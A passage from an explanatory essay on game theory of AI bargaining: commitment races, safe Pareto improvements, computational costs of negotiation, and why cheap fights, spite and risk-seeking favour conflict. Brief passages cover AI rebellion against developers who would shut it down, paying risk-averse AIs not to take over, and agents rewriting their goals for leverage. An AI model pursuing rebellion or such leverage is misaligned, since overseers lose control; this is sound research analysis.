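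Delay usually shrinks as stubbornness becomes rarer. If A's interest rate were 5 percent instead of 10, B would give in immediately 90 percent of the time. At that rate, if the chance of stubbornness were 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, B would give in immediately 99 percent of the time. But when the parties are exactly matched and the only stubborn demand is for 60, the expected loss remains however small the chance of stubbornness is. Two copies of the same AI model could easily be exactly matched.

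Inspection could remove the delay through unravelling, because a stubborn party would want to prove it was stubborn. But an agent would then gain by making itself truly stubborn before its rival did.

### Races to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that some agents may want to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. He was concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's earlier bad behaviour has limited their options. If such an agent sees that A is already bound to demand 60, it takes the remaining 40. Its willingness to do so makes committing first attractive.

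Two agents can make incompatible commitments because each needs time to find out what the other has done. Suppose A and B each become ready to commit to demanding 60 at a random moment within 100 seconds, and verifying a commitment takes one second. An agent that verifies the other's commitment before making its own gives in, so they clash only if they commit within one second of each other, which happens about 2 percent of the time. If both hurry and become ready at random moments within the same two seconds, they clash 75 percent of the time.

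Agent A could avoid this conflict by dropping its demand for 60 if it verifies that its rival has made an incompatible commitment. But a rival who knows that A will back down has an incentive to make a high demand, so A may prefer a commitment with no exceptions, as DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for 2026.

An agent could also avoid learning what its rival has done. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. Avoiding this knowledge stops a rival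 from gaining by moving first, but if both agents do it, they commit without knowing each other's demands, as A and B did in the original example.

DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, combines these choices in one model. Before bargaining begins, each agent can do three things:

- It can commit to limits on the program that will bargain for it, or settle on a single program.
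- It can open or close channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for instance by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

Bargaining begins once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. The programs then output their demands and what they will do if those demands clash. One program might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and at least half otherwise.

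In the model, two premises of the optimistic argument hold: every commitment is fully credible, and there is no private information of the kind Fearon described. But the agents need not reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs beforehand about each other's commitments. Two agents that each thought the other had a 0.1 chance of demanding 60 would fit the model, and would clash.

Assuming equilibrium is easier to justify when agents have dealt with each other many times or have a common design that lets them predict each other. New agents from rival developers may have neither, and the next section discusses the limits of prediction. But DiGiovanni's model is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how often agents would clash. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers, either of which might discourage extreme demands.

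### Making unfair demands unprofitable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, proposed a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to reach some deals without inviting exploitation. An agent can accept a deal it considers unfair, as long as the other side gains nothing from the unfairness. A comment on the forum post *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes a common version, in which the agent rejects unfair offers at random, with a probability that rises with the unfairness of the offer.

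Suppose B thinks that a 50–50 split is fair and A demands 60 of 100. If B accepts with probability just under 5/6, A averages just under 50, so A would do better by asking for 50. If A believes that 60 is fair and won't ask for less, the two still make a deal about five times in six.

When the parties disagree in this way, the rule wastes about 17 of the 100 units on average, and B gets about 33 instead of the 40 it would get by always accepting. The waste grows with the disagreement. If A demanded 80, B would have to refuse more than three-eighths of the time.

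In another version, which involves no chance, each party receives what the other considers its fair share, so A gets 50 and B gets 40. They have to give up the remaining 10, but A can't gain by exaggerating what it considers fair, because B's view of fairness determines A's share.

Both versions deter high demands only if the other side learns about them before it commits. If A locks in 60 before it knows how B will respond, B's refusals can't change A's demand. The rule therefore limits exploitation and allows some deals, but it can't ensure that agents with different ideas of fairness bargain efficiently.

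### Keeping the same demands but avoiding the war

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on a fair division or estimate how likely they are to clash.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both send armies to claim it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could send their leaders without armies, but an armed country would invade an unarmed one, so neither will disarm alone.

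Each country can improve on this by giving its commission two binding instructions, on condition that the other country does the same. The commission must not raise an army, and it must treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were worth −3. Each commission then faces the same choices and payoffs as before, and should claim the desert in the same cases. But when both claim it, the leaders have a harmless dispute, which is actually worth 1 to each country.

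In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each commission sends an army a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one case in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. They would also help if war had been much more likely, because they turn every war into a harmless dispute and leave the other results unchanged.

This assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

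The commissions still have to treat a clash as a bad outcome, because making clashes less harmful can encourage higher demands. Suppose A and B in the 60/40 example each received 20 from a clash instead of nothing. Demanding 60 would then be the better choice for either party if the other's chance of demanding 60 was below a third. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance of a clash would rise from 4 to 11 percent, and the average amount each party receives would fall from 48 to 46.7.

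DiGiovanni's agenda describes a related method called a *surrogate goal*. An agent builds a successor that cares about some new thing slightly more than about the agent's real goal. Threatening the new thing is then more effective than threatening the real goal, and carrying out that threat doesn't harm what the agent originally cared about. Agents could also agree to follow the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

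### Versions that outsiders can check

A country can't easily prove that its commission really fears a harmless dispute. So in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked for commitments that others can check by watching what the parties do.

In the main example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can assert its claim by sending a navy or making an announcement. If only one sends a navy, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send navies, each gets -10. Either could also claim the whole seaway, but a country that does so alone provokes an outcry that benefits its rival, so neither normally would.

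The countries instead write "navy" or "announcement" on paper and reveal their choices together. They have agreed in advance on the outcome of each combination. If one writes "navy" and the other "announcement", for example, they hold a lottery in which the first has a two-thirds chance of controlling the whole seaway and the second has a one-third chance. The winner's payoff is 8 and the loser's is −1, so their expected payoffs are 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 0.

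The plan turns every original payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. Two announcements then give each country 3.2, and two navies give each −4 instead of −10. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for two navies, which doesn't fit their formula. An even chance of −10 and 2 would produce the required −4.) Since the new payoffs keep the same structure, the countries should write down the choices they would otherwise have made. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce the results without anyone inspecting how the countries make decisions.

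This works because sharing the chance to control the whole seaway is worth more in total than anything the countries would normally achieve. The 60/40 example has no such unused gain, because splits of 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60 already use all 100 units. A safe Pareto improvement must therefore leave these splits unchanged. Any rescaling that leaves 40, 50 and 60 unchanged also leaves the zero from a clash unchanged, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem rules out this kind of improvement.

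Payments between the parties don't help in this example either, but *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that an outsider can. Suppose A and B write down their demands and agree never to fight over them. If both write 60, they give the entire 100 to an outsider who has bought the right to it in advance. Each still gets nothing from a clash, so neither has a new reason to demand more. An outsider who expects clashes 4 percent of the time would pay up to 4 for this right, which would raise A's and B's averages from 48 to 50.

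The outsider profits when A and B clash, so the scheme fails if the outsider can provoke a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider has no such influence, that A and B make no earlier commitments, and that the price doesn't change A and B's beliefs about each other. The most powerful AIs might also struggle to find an outsider whom they both trusted and who could make them pay.

### A guaranteed minimum

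Several safe Pareto improvements may be available, and the parties may prefer different ones. They could then clash over the improvement just as they clashed over the original division. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's 2024 paper offers a partial solution using programs that renegotiate:

1. Each program contains an original strategy, and the programs check whether those strategies would clash.
2. If they would, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead. This set can depend on how the other program chooses its own.
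3. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that both accept and that neither can improve on within the overlap without hurting the other.
4. If they don't overlap, the original clash goes ahead.

Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each is willing to accept enough outcomes that both are guaranteed at least what they would get from their worst efficient deal. In the 60/40 example, the worst efficient deal for either party gives it 40, so both get at least 40 even when both demand 60. A can safely accept this fallback because it gives B no more than B would have received by conceding. A can still get 60 if B is willing to give it.

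DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that this kind of renegotiation can't guarantee more. Each party may refuse anything less than its own favourite deal because it believes the other will eventually accept that deal. Even if the parties must make some progress in every round, they may take tiny steps while each waits for the other to concede. The fallback in the example still wastes 20 units.

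The guarantee also depends on which deals are possible. If the parties could agree to give one of them everything, the worst efficient payoff for each would be 0, the same as in a clash, so the guarantee would not help in the example. It would help if a clash left each party with −50. The guarantee therefore mainly protects against outcomes worse than complete surrender.

### Why agents might not adopt these improvements

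An improvement that is safe for given demands can leave both parties worse off if they demand more because they expect it to protect them. If a clash in the 60/40 example gave each party the guaranteed 40, demanding 60 would never be worse than demanding 40, and would sometimes be better. If both therefore always demanded 60, each would get 40, less than the 48 it averages in the original mixed equilibrium.

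DiGiovanni expects agents to join only if their counterparts won't respond in this way, but researchers haven't settled how to define that condition. One definition requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side joins. A stricter one requires the agent to make the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side would refuse to join. An agent that always demands 60 because it expects others to join, but would otherwise have demanded 50, meets only the first definition.

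The agenda lists further gaps in the 2024 result, which assumes that agents commit independently of each other, that nobody bargains harder against agents that offer a fallback, and that agents can verify how a program would have responded to commitments the other side didn't make. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need the first assumption. The published algorithm also needs repair, because it offers the fallback even to a counterpart that renegotiates more aggressively, which invites exploitation.

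Agents might also lose the option of using safe Pareto improvements before they understand its value, because an early AI or its developers could make a crude commitment that rules them out. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use these improvements without special encouragement, but he doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. His informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them.

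Even a sensible precaution could have this effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give it. The AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests that the developers could have prevented this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval if nobody was left to give it.

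## The costs of computing an agreement

In the models described so far, thinking mostly takes no time or electricity. A knows what every deal is worth to it, finds the best one and anticipates B's reply. The fifth premise of the optimistic argument is that any time and electricity used are small compared with what a deal saves. Agents have to work out what they want, find a good package of terms, communicate it and predict how the other side will respond. Faster computers help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

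### Working out what a deal is worth

In *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000) and *Bargaining with limited computation* (2001), Larson and Sandholm treated each choice of what to compute as a move in the bargaining game. In their example, two delivery companies can each plan their own routes or pool their vehicles and deliveries. Route planning is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The companies therefore use software that always has some plan ready and improves it the longer it runs. Until a deadline, each company keeps choosing whether to work on its own routes, the other's routes or a joint plan. One of them then makes a final offer. If the other refuses, each uses its own plan.

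Suppose companies A and B each have ten hours of computing and existing routes worth 10, and A will make the offer. Ten hours would raise the value of A's own plan to 15 or B's to 30, or produce a joint plan worth 60. Larson and Sandholm proved that a company that can't make the offer does best by working only on its own routes. B does this, which raises the least it will accept from 10 to 30. A works only on the joint plan, offers B 30 and keeps 30.

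Nobody uses the plan that B spent ten hours on, and its only effect is to shift 20 units from A to B. If B's ten hours could instead have improved the joint plan to 75, the companies would have had 15 more to share. But B won't help with the joint plan unless A can bind itself to a fair split, because helping would leave B with only its old routes to fall back on at the deadline.

Computing can also create private information. Suppose ten hours of work on B's routes is equally likely to produce a plan worth 20 or 40, and only B sees the result. A averages 25 if it offers B 20 but gets only 20 if it offers 40, so it offers 20. B refuses if its plan is worth 40, which happens half the time, and the companies then get 50 in total instead of 60.

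A may do better by spending its first hour on B's problem. If that hour reveals which result B will get, and A still has time to compute a joint plan worth 58, A can make the right offer every time and average 28. In this case, strategic computing makes the bargaining more efficient. Larson and Sandholm found that when results are uncertain, the company making the offer may switch several times between the three problems. *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* presents a later model in which the parties compute while they negotiate, so each has to plan its offers and calculations together.

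Rules that reward honesty don't fully solve this. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders who know their own values do best to bid them, whatever the others do. Larson and Sandholm cite a 1996 result by Sandholm that when a bidder can choose whether to do a calculation before bidding, the best choice depends on the other bidders. There is little point in working out a value precisely if someone else will certainly bid more.

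### Finding a good package

Many deals combine several issues, such as price, delivery date and warranty. If each issue has five possible levels, the number of packages grows quickly:

| Issues | Possible packages | Time to check them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 3 milliseconds |
| 10 | About 9.8 million | 10 seconds |
| 20 | About 95 trillion | 3 years |
| 30 | About 930 million trillion | 30 million years |

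A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about four more issues in the same time.

The search is easy if the issues don't affect each other and the parties can pay each other. A package is then worth the sum of what its terms are worth separately, so the parties can take each issue in turn and choose the level with the highest combined value. With twenty issues of five levels each, they consider only 100 levels. If each issue affects only the next one on the list, the parties can still find the best package by working along the list and comparing 475 pairs of levels from neighbouring issues.

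The search becomes hard when many issues interact in irregular ways. Suppose a new warehouse and a new delivery schedule would each lose 5 alone but gain 20 together. Parties who improve a draft by changing one term at a time will reject both. Uncertainty adds terms, because the parties may need to say what happens if prices rise or goods spoil. The language models that Sajja and colleagues tested had more trouble under such uncertainty.

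However, agents can avoid a fight without finding the best package. In the dispute over 100 units, an equal split is easy to find and leaves both sides better off than fighting. An agent that can't search 95 trillion packages can still accept the best of the first million, if that is better than no deal. The difficulty of searching therefore better explains why capable agents might miss some gains than why they would go to war.

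### Communicating preferences

Bargaining efficiently may require too much communication, even between honest agents. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied how agents can divide a set of different items efficiently when each knows only what the items are worth to itself. An agent may value a combination at more or less than the sum of its parts. For example, a left shoe and a right shoe are worth more together. *L* items form 2<sup>*L*</sup> − 1 combinations, so with 30 items, one agent's complete list of values contains more than a billion numbers. Nisan and Segal proved that finding the best division can require at least as much communication as sending that complete list.

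The proof pairs each possible valuation for A with one for B that makes every division of the items equally good in total. Suppose two of these pairs led to the same messages and therefore the same division. Each agent sees only its own valuation and what the other has sent, so combining A's valuation from either pair with B's from the other would also lead to those messages and that division. But any change to the division that lowers the total for one of these mixed pairs raises it for the other, so the same division can't be best for both unless A's two valuations are identical. Each possible valuation for A therefore needs its own messages.

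Accepting less than the maximum value doesn't always reduce the communication to a practical amount. Two agents can guarantee half the possible value by selling all the items as one lot to whoever values it more. Guaranteeing any more than half can require them to exchange at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items, which is about 155 million for 30 items and 10<sup>29</sup> for 100. At a trillion bits a second, sending 10<sup>29</sup> bits would take about three billion years.

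Structure in the preferences can reduce these requirements enormously:

- If the items are substitutes, so that raising the price of some never makes an agent want fewer of the others, a single price for each item is enough, and agents can find the prices quickly.
- If each extra item is worth less the more an agent already has, guaranteeing more than 99.5 percent of the value of 100 items can still take about 10<sup>29</sup> bits. But the agents can guarantee half by assigning the items one at a time to whoever announces the higher extra value, which takes only 200 numbers.
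- If the items are identical, an exact solution for a million of them can require a million numbers. Agents who each value the whole lot at no more than 100 can come within 2 of the best total by exchanging about 4,000 bits.

Nisan and Segal's bound covers every possible valuation, and most of those have no short description. An AI agent's preferences, however, come from a program of limited size. If the program fits into a terabyte, the agent could send it in eight seconds at a trillion bits a second. The other side would then have to run it to find out what each combination of items is worth to the agent, so sending the program replaces communication with computation. At one second per combination, evaluating every combination of 30 items would take 34 years. The agent would also reveal all its private information unless it used one of the secure methods described earlier.

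### Agreeing on the facts

Agents who only need to agree on an estimate, such as the odds of winning a fight, have a much easier task. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that honest, rational agents with a common prior can't knowingly go on holding different estimates of the same probability. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that if they repeatedly tell each other their current estimates, on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring those estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each agent knows.

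The limit exists because the agents start with a limited amount of uncertainty. Each round that leaves them more than ε apart with probability above δ uses up, on average, at least δε² of it. They need roughly a thousand messages, each needing only two bits, to be within 10 percentage points of each other 90 percent of the time. That precision would be more than enough in the dispute over 100 units, where a deal is possible even if the two sides' estimates differ by more than 10 points.

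Aaronson's result leaves out much of what makes bargaining difficult. It assumes the agents are honest, although each would gain by overstating its chances. They agree only on an estimate, and could still disagree about how to divide the resource. Calculating the messages may also take a lot of computation. Aaronson's method for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and this exponent is on the order of a billion for the tolerances above. He called the method impractical but expected that others could improve it.

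The estimate they agree on need not be accurate. Suppose A must attack B's base from the north or the south, and wins only if it attacks the weak side. A knows only which side it will attack, and B knows only which side is weak. Both put A's chance of winning at 50 percent, so they agree immediately, although together they know who would win. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) shows that the agreed estimate is accurate when the parties' information is *substitutable*, meaning roughly that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. A and B can avoid this fight without an accurate estimate, because both would accept an equal split.

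Inaccuracy matters more when the parties have to act on their agreement. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studied agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. Reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits, even when another method would need few. The guaranteed benefit of agreement also shrinks exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

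Agents from rival developers may not share a prior either. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, dropped that assumption and considered *N* agents, human or artificial, who must reach approximate agreement on *M* objectives. In the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits, however much computing power they have. For 10,000 agents, 20 objectives and a tolerance ε of 1 percent, this is around 13 billion bits, which computers can exchange quickly, so the requirement alone isn't prohibitive.

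A larger obstacle is the number of possible states of the world. The number of messages required by Nayebi's method for reaching agreement without a common prior grows in proportion to the number of states, and Nayebi proved that such growth is unavoidable for a broad class of methods. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states. An earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), also found that agents can take exponentially longer to agree when they have to learn each other's beliefs by sampling.

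### Predicting an equally capable rival

Agents could avoid incompatible demands by predicting each other, but predicting an equally complex rival is hard. Suppose A and B can each run a billion steps of computation before they choose. If B's choice depends on its last step and its reasoning has no shortcut, A must run all billion steps to predict it, which leaves none for A's own decision. Giving both agents a trillion steps doesn't help, because B can use the extra steps to think longer. A needs more computing power than B to predict B's choice and still make its own, so the two agents can't both do this.

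If A and B simulate each other, then A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on. An agent can end this regress by stopping at random, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs do when they sometimes disclose without checking. But if each level has a 1 percent chance of stopping, the chain of simulations will average 100 levels.

No prediction method can work against every rival. Suppose A had a program that always predicted B's choice. If B could run the same program on itself in time, it could see what A expected and do the opposite. A bargainer usually has no reason to defy predictions for their own sake, but it may well want to hide how little it would accept. Others can learn how willing Clifton's civilisations are to fight only through computationally intensive simulation, so these civilisations might be hard to predict even if they wanted to be understood.

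Rough predictions are often enough. When A and B each choose between demanding 60 and 40, A only needs to know whether the chance that B will demand 60 is above or below 0.2. If that chance is 0.9, a crude model of B is enough. But in the equilibrium where both randomise, the chance is exactly 0.2, and a slight underestimate would lead A to demand 60 every time. If B's choice depends on chance or on facts that A can't observe, A would need about 250 simulations of B to reliably distinguish a chance of 0.15 from one of 0.2.

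Agents who want a deal can make themselves easier to predict. A could hand its bargaining to a short, simple program, or B could give A a proof of how it will respond. The cooperating programs of Barasz and colleagues search for a proof about the other program's behaviour instead of running it. A simple program may miss complicated package deals, though, and its owner has to trust it with the whole negotiation.

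### Costs paid before the talks

Some of these costs fall on a party before it knows whether bargaining will be worthwhile. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (Anderlini and Felli, 2006) showed that such costs can prevent a deal even when they are smaller than the gain, because each party has already spent the money by the time they negotiate and can't use it as a reason to demand more. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*.

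In the earlier example, a filter costing 60 would prevent 100 units of damage, for a gain of 40. Suppose the factory has the right to emit smoke and can make a single final offer. It will ask for almost 100, leaving the neighbour with almost none of the gain. If the neighbour must first spend 1 to work out how much damage the smoke does, it would be worse off taking part, so it stays away and the gain of 40 is lost.

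The factory would be willing to pay the 1 itself. But as Anderlini and Felli point out, the parties would have to negotiate that payment, and preparing for this negotiation is also costly. If the factory makes the final offer there too, the neighbour again has no reason to turn up. Another round of talks about who pays for those preparations would have the same problem.

A cost this small matters only when one side expects almost none of the gain. If the neighbour expected a tenth of the gain, it would receive 4 and be willing to spend 1. But if preparation cost each side 10, the neighbour would need to expect at least a quarter of the gain, even though the total cost would be only half the gain. Lower computing costs reduce the problem. In this example, the factory would also avoid it if it could publicly bind itself to a price of 95, because the neighbour would know in advance that it stood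 to gain.

### Whether the cost of thinking excuses the loss

Defenders of the optimistic argument could reply that an agreement is efficient in the only sense that matters if it is the best one given the costs of thought. This is reasonable for a single decision-maker. If another year of searching would cost 10 and improve a package by 4, stopping is sensible, and it would be odd to call the result wasteful.

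The reply is weaker for two bargainers, because each decides what to compute for its own benefit. With the same twenty hours of computing, the delivery companies could have had 15 more to share. The factory and its neighbour could have gained 39 after paying for the neighbour's calculation. A fairer test is whether the parties, facing the same costs of thinking, could have thought in a way that left both better off. B's unused plan and the missing filter count as losses by this test, but a package that would have cost too much to find does not.

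The reply can also become circular, like the "super Coase theorem", if every failure to agree counts as a sensible way to limit computation. Two agents that fought because neither had time to check a treaty would then count as having bargained efficiently, although both would have been better off signing it.

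## When conflict is cheap for the agents

The width of the bargaining range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so anything that reduces those losses leaves fewer deals that both sides prefer to a fight. AI agents may be able to fight with unusually small losses.

### What an agent with backups can lose

Much of the harm war does to people is death, injury and grief. An AI agent that keeps copies of itself in several places can lose some and carry on. If a rival destroys one of its data centres, it loses the hardware, the work done there since the last backup, and the time it takes to restart elsewhere. Similarly, a state that fights with uncrewed weapons loses machines instead of soldiers.

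Fearon's model implies that such savings make agreement harder. Suppose backups cut the costs in the original dispute over 100 units from 10 and 25 to 1 and 2.5. The range of shares for A that both sides would accept then narrows from 40–75 to 49–52.5. Both would still accept an equal split, but only because the odds are even. If A had a 55 percent chance of winning, it would expect 54 from a fight and refuse 50. With the old costs, it would have expected 45 and accepted.

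To avoid a fight, the two sides must also agree more closely about who would win. They now fight if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 103.5 percent, down from 135, so they would fight if each put its chance at 52 percent.

Each side still has a reason to reduce its own losses from conflict. Suppose the two always settle in the middle of the range, which gives A 57.5 at first. If A cuts its loss to 1, its share rises to 62. If B then cuts its loss to 2.5, A's share falls to 50.75. Together they have shrunk the range from 35 units to 3.5, even though neither wanted a fight.

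Backups have limits, because data centres are expensive and an enemy that finds every copy can destroy the agent for good. How much a backup reduces the agent's loss also depends on what the agent cares about. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses how much running instances of a model might care about one another. An instance might value resources that go to other instances as much as its own, or not at all. If it cares only about itself, a surviving backup doesn't make up for that instance's destruction.

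Agents can also have little to lose from conflict because peace offers them so little. Forethought points out that an AI whose developers would modify it or shut it down for openly pursuing its goals has little to lose from a failed rebellion.

### Whether cheaper fights waste more

A narrower range doesn't always mean more waste, because each fight also destroys less. The overall effect depends on what the parties are hiding.

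In the earlier example, B's cost of fighting is either 25 or 5, and only B knows which. If every cost, including A's, is multiplied by the same factor *s*, an offer that satisfies both types of B leaves A with 50 + 5*s*, while the low offer gives A an average of 50 + 11*s*. A therefore makes the low offer whatever *s* is, and a fight follows 40 percent of the time. Each fight wastes 15*s*, so the expected loss is 6*s*. If backups cut all the costs by nine-tenths, the expected loss falls from 6 to 0.6, and fights are no more common.

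Suppose instead that B hides its strength. Each side loses *c* if they fight, and B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 50 or 60 percent. A again makes a single final offer. If A offers 60 − *c*, both types accept and A keeps 40 + *c*. If A offers 50 − *c*, only the weaker type accepts. A keeps 50 + *c* half the time and expects 40 − *c* from a fight the other half, for an average of 45. A therefore risks a fight only if *c* is below 5.

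| Cost of fighting to each side | Chance of a fight | Expected loss to both sides together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.1 |

Cutting each side's cost of fighting from 6 to 4 raises the chance of a fight from zero to one half. The expected loss is greatest when the cost is just below the threshold, where it is almost 5, and shrinks as the cost falls further. In the hidden-cost example, lowering the cost also reduced the difference between B's two types, but here a strong B always demands 10 more than a weak one, however little a fight costs.

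Some of these fights happen because A can make a final offer. An arbitrator could prevent them as long as fighting cost each side at least 2.5. If fighting cost less, a strong B would demand more than 57.5 and A more than 42.5, so no procedure could always prevent a fight.

The same limit applies when both parties hide their strength, as Fey and Ramsay also found. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) calculates the lowest possible chance of conflict in an example where each side has four equally likely levels of strength. Multiplying that chance by the share that conflict destroys gives the average loss.

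| Share of the prize that a fight destroys | Lowest possible chance of a fight | Average loss out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | 11% | 3.0 |
| 25% | 21% | 5.4 |
| 20% | 41% | 8.3 |
| 15% | 53% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 83% | 8.3 |

The loss must eventually fall, because fights that destroy 1 percent of the prize can't waste more than 1 percent of it. But fights don't become rarer. As the share destroyed approaches zero, the chance of a fight in this example approaches a limit of at least 15 in 16 under any procedure. If strength varies continuously, the chance approaches certainty.

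Avoiding a fight saves only what the fight would have destroyed, and a weak party will admit its weakness only if it gets part of that saving. When a fight would destroy almost nothing, the saving is too small to keep weak parties from posing as strong unless a claim of strength nearly always leads to a fight. Agents that lose very little by fighting could therefore bargain almost perfectly efficiently, by their own standards, and still fight nearly every time.

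### Spite, refusal to forgive and appetite for risk

Some preferences make conflict seem less bad to an agent even when it destroys just as much. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. They count vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups as forms of spite.

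Suppose A and B are spiteful, and each values a unit lost by the other as much as *k* units gained for itself. In the original dispute, this narrows the bargaining range from 35 to 35(1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 0.2, A demands at least 45.8 and B at least 30.8, which leaves a range of about 23. If *k* is 0.5, the range is about 12. It disappears when *k* reaches 1, because each side then minds the other's gain as much as it values its own. If only one side is spiteful, the range is 35/(1 + *k*), so some deal remains unless that side cares only about harming the other.

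Clifton also describes *unforgiving* agents, which would rather punish a counterpart indefinitely than accept anything less than their preferred settlement. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one.

An agent might even give itself such a preference. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has visibly rewritten its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both have done this, no split satisfies them both, so they get nothing. This outcome is efficient under their new preferences, but judged by their original goals, they have wasted the whole $100.

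Miller and colleagues think an agent would change itself in this way only if others could observe the change and the agent expected it to serve its original goals better. That limits how far such changes can spread. Aggressive agents do best against passive ones and worst against each other, so a population could settle into a mixture of the two.

Risk-seeking also narrows the range, because risk-seeking agents prefer a gamble to a certain share of the same average value. They can largely avoid this problem if they can bind themselves to a lottery, like the earlier coin toss. But they are also more willing to make offers that the other side may refuse. In the hidden-strength example where each side loses 6 if they fight, A can keep 46 for certain or average 45 by risking a fight, so even a mild taste for risk could lead it to gamble.

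Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that an AI's aggression depends mainly on how much it values cooperation compared with winning or losing a conflict. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argues that all but a narrow class of goals would make an AI risk-averse about resources. Such an AI would accept credible offers of cooperation unless it was very confident of winning.

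Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of it to cooperate. Forethought calculates that a strongly risk-averse AI with the same odds would settle for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day, even if it thought humans were only 51 percent likely to pay. No payment would be enough if the AI thought its rebellion was more likely to succeed than humans were to keep their promise.

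### How training could favour these preferences

Developers could accidentally encourage spite by keeping the agents that score highest relative to the others. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players can occasionally lower an opponent's score by 100 points without losing any points themselves and without the opponent noticing. Although this does nothing for a player who only wants points, a player who wants a high rank would always do it, and would even give up a few of its own points for the chance.

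The incentive to harm others is strongest with few competitors. Suppose each agent's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. With two agents, a point lost by the opponent is worth as much as a point gained, so *k* is 1 and the bargaining range disappears. With eleven agents, *k* is 0.1 and the range in the original dispute is still about 29 wide. Oesterheld adds that a large field doesn't always weaken this incentive, because if only two competitors have a realistic chance of winning, they have a strong incentive to harm each other when they meet.

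Rewarding only the top few also encourages risk-taking. An agent that scores 100 and comes first one time in ten, and otherwise scores nothing, may earn more than one that reliably scores 90 and finishes in the middle.

Macé and colleagues describe other ways in which training could produce spite. Spite might help an agent as a commitment device, because opponents give more to an agent that seems willing to suffer in a fight. An AI that learns from human examples might copy people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Training could also leave harsh punishments uncorrected. If every agent cooperates because it fears endless retaliation, no agent ever retaliates during training, so the agents never learn that the punishment is excessive.

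Some remedies look easy to implement. Developers could select agents by their absolute scores, or replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For tournaments, Oesterheld suggests dividing competitors into two groups. Each agent would play only against the other group and be ranked only within its own, so it would gain nothing by harming an opponent. But each agent would face only about half as many opponents, so its score would be a less reliable measure of skill.

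It is uncertain how much difference such changes would make. The reasons to expect spite come mostly from theory and analogies with evolution, and Macé and colleagues treat reliable tests for it as future work. Developers would also want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and this punishment can be hard to distinguish from spite. Others might offer worse deals to an AI they saw as less spiteful, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small.

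### Who pays for a cheap fight

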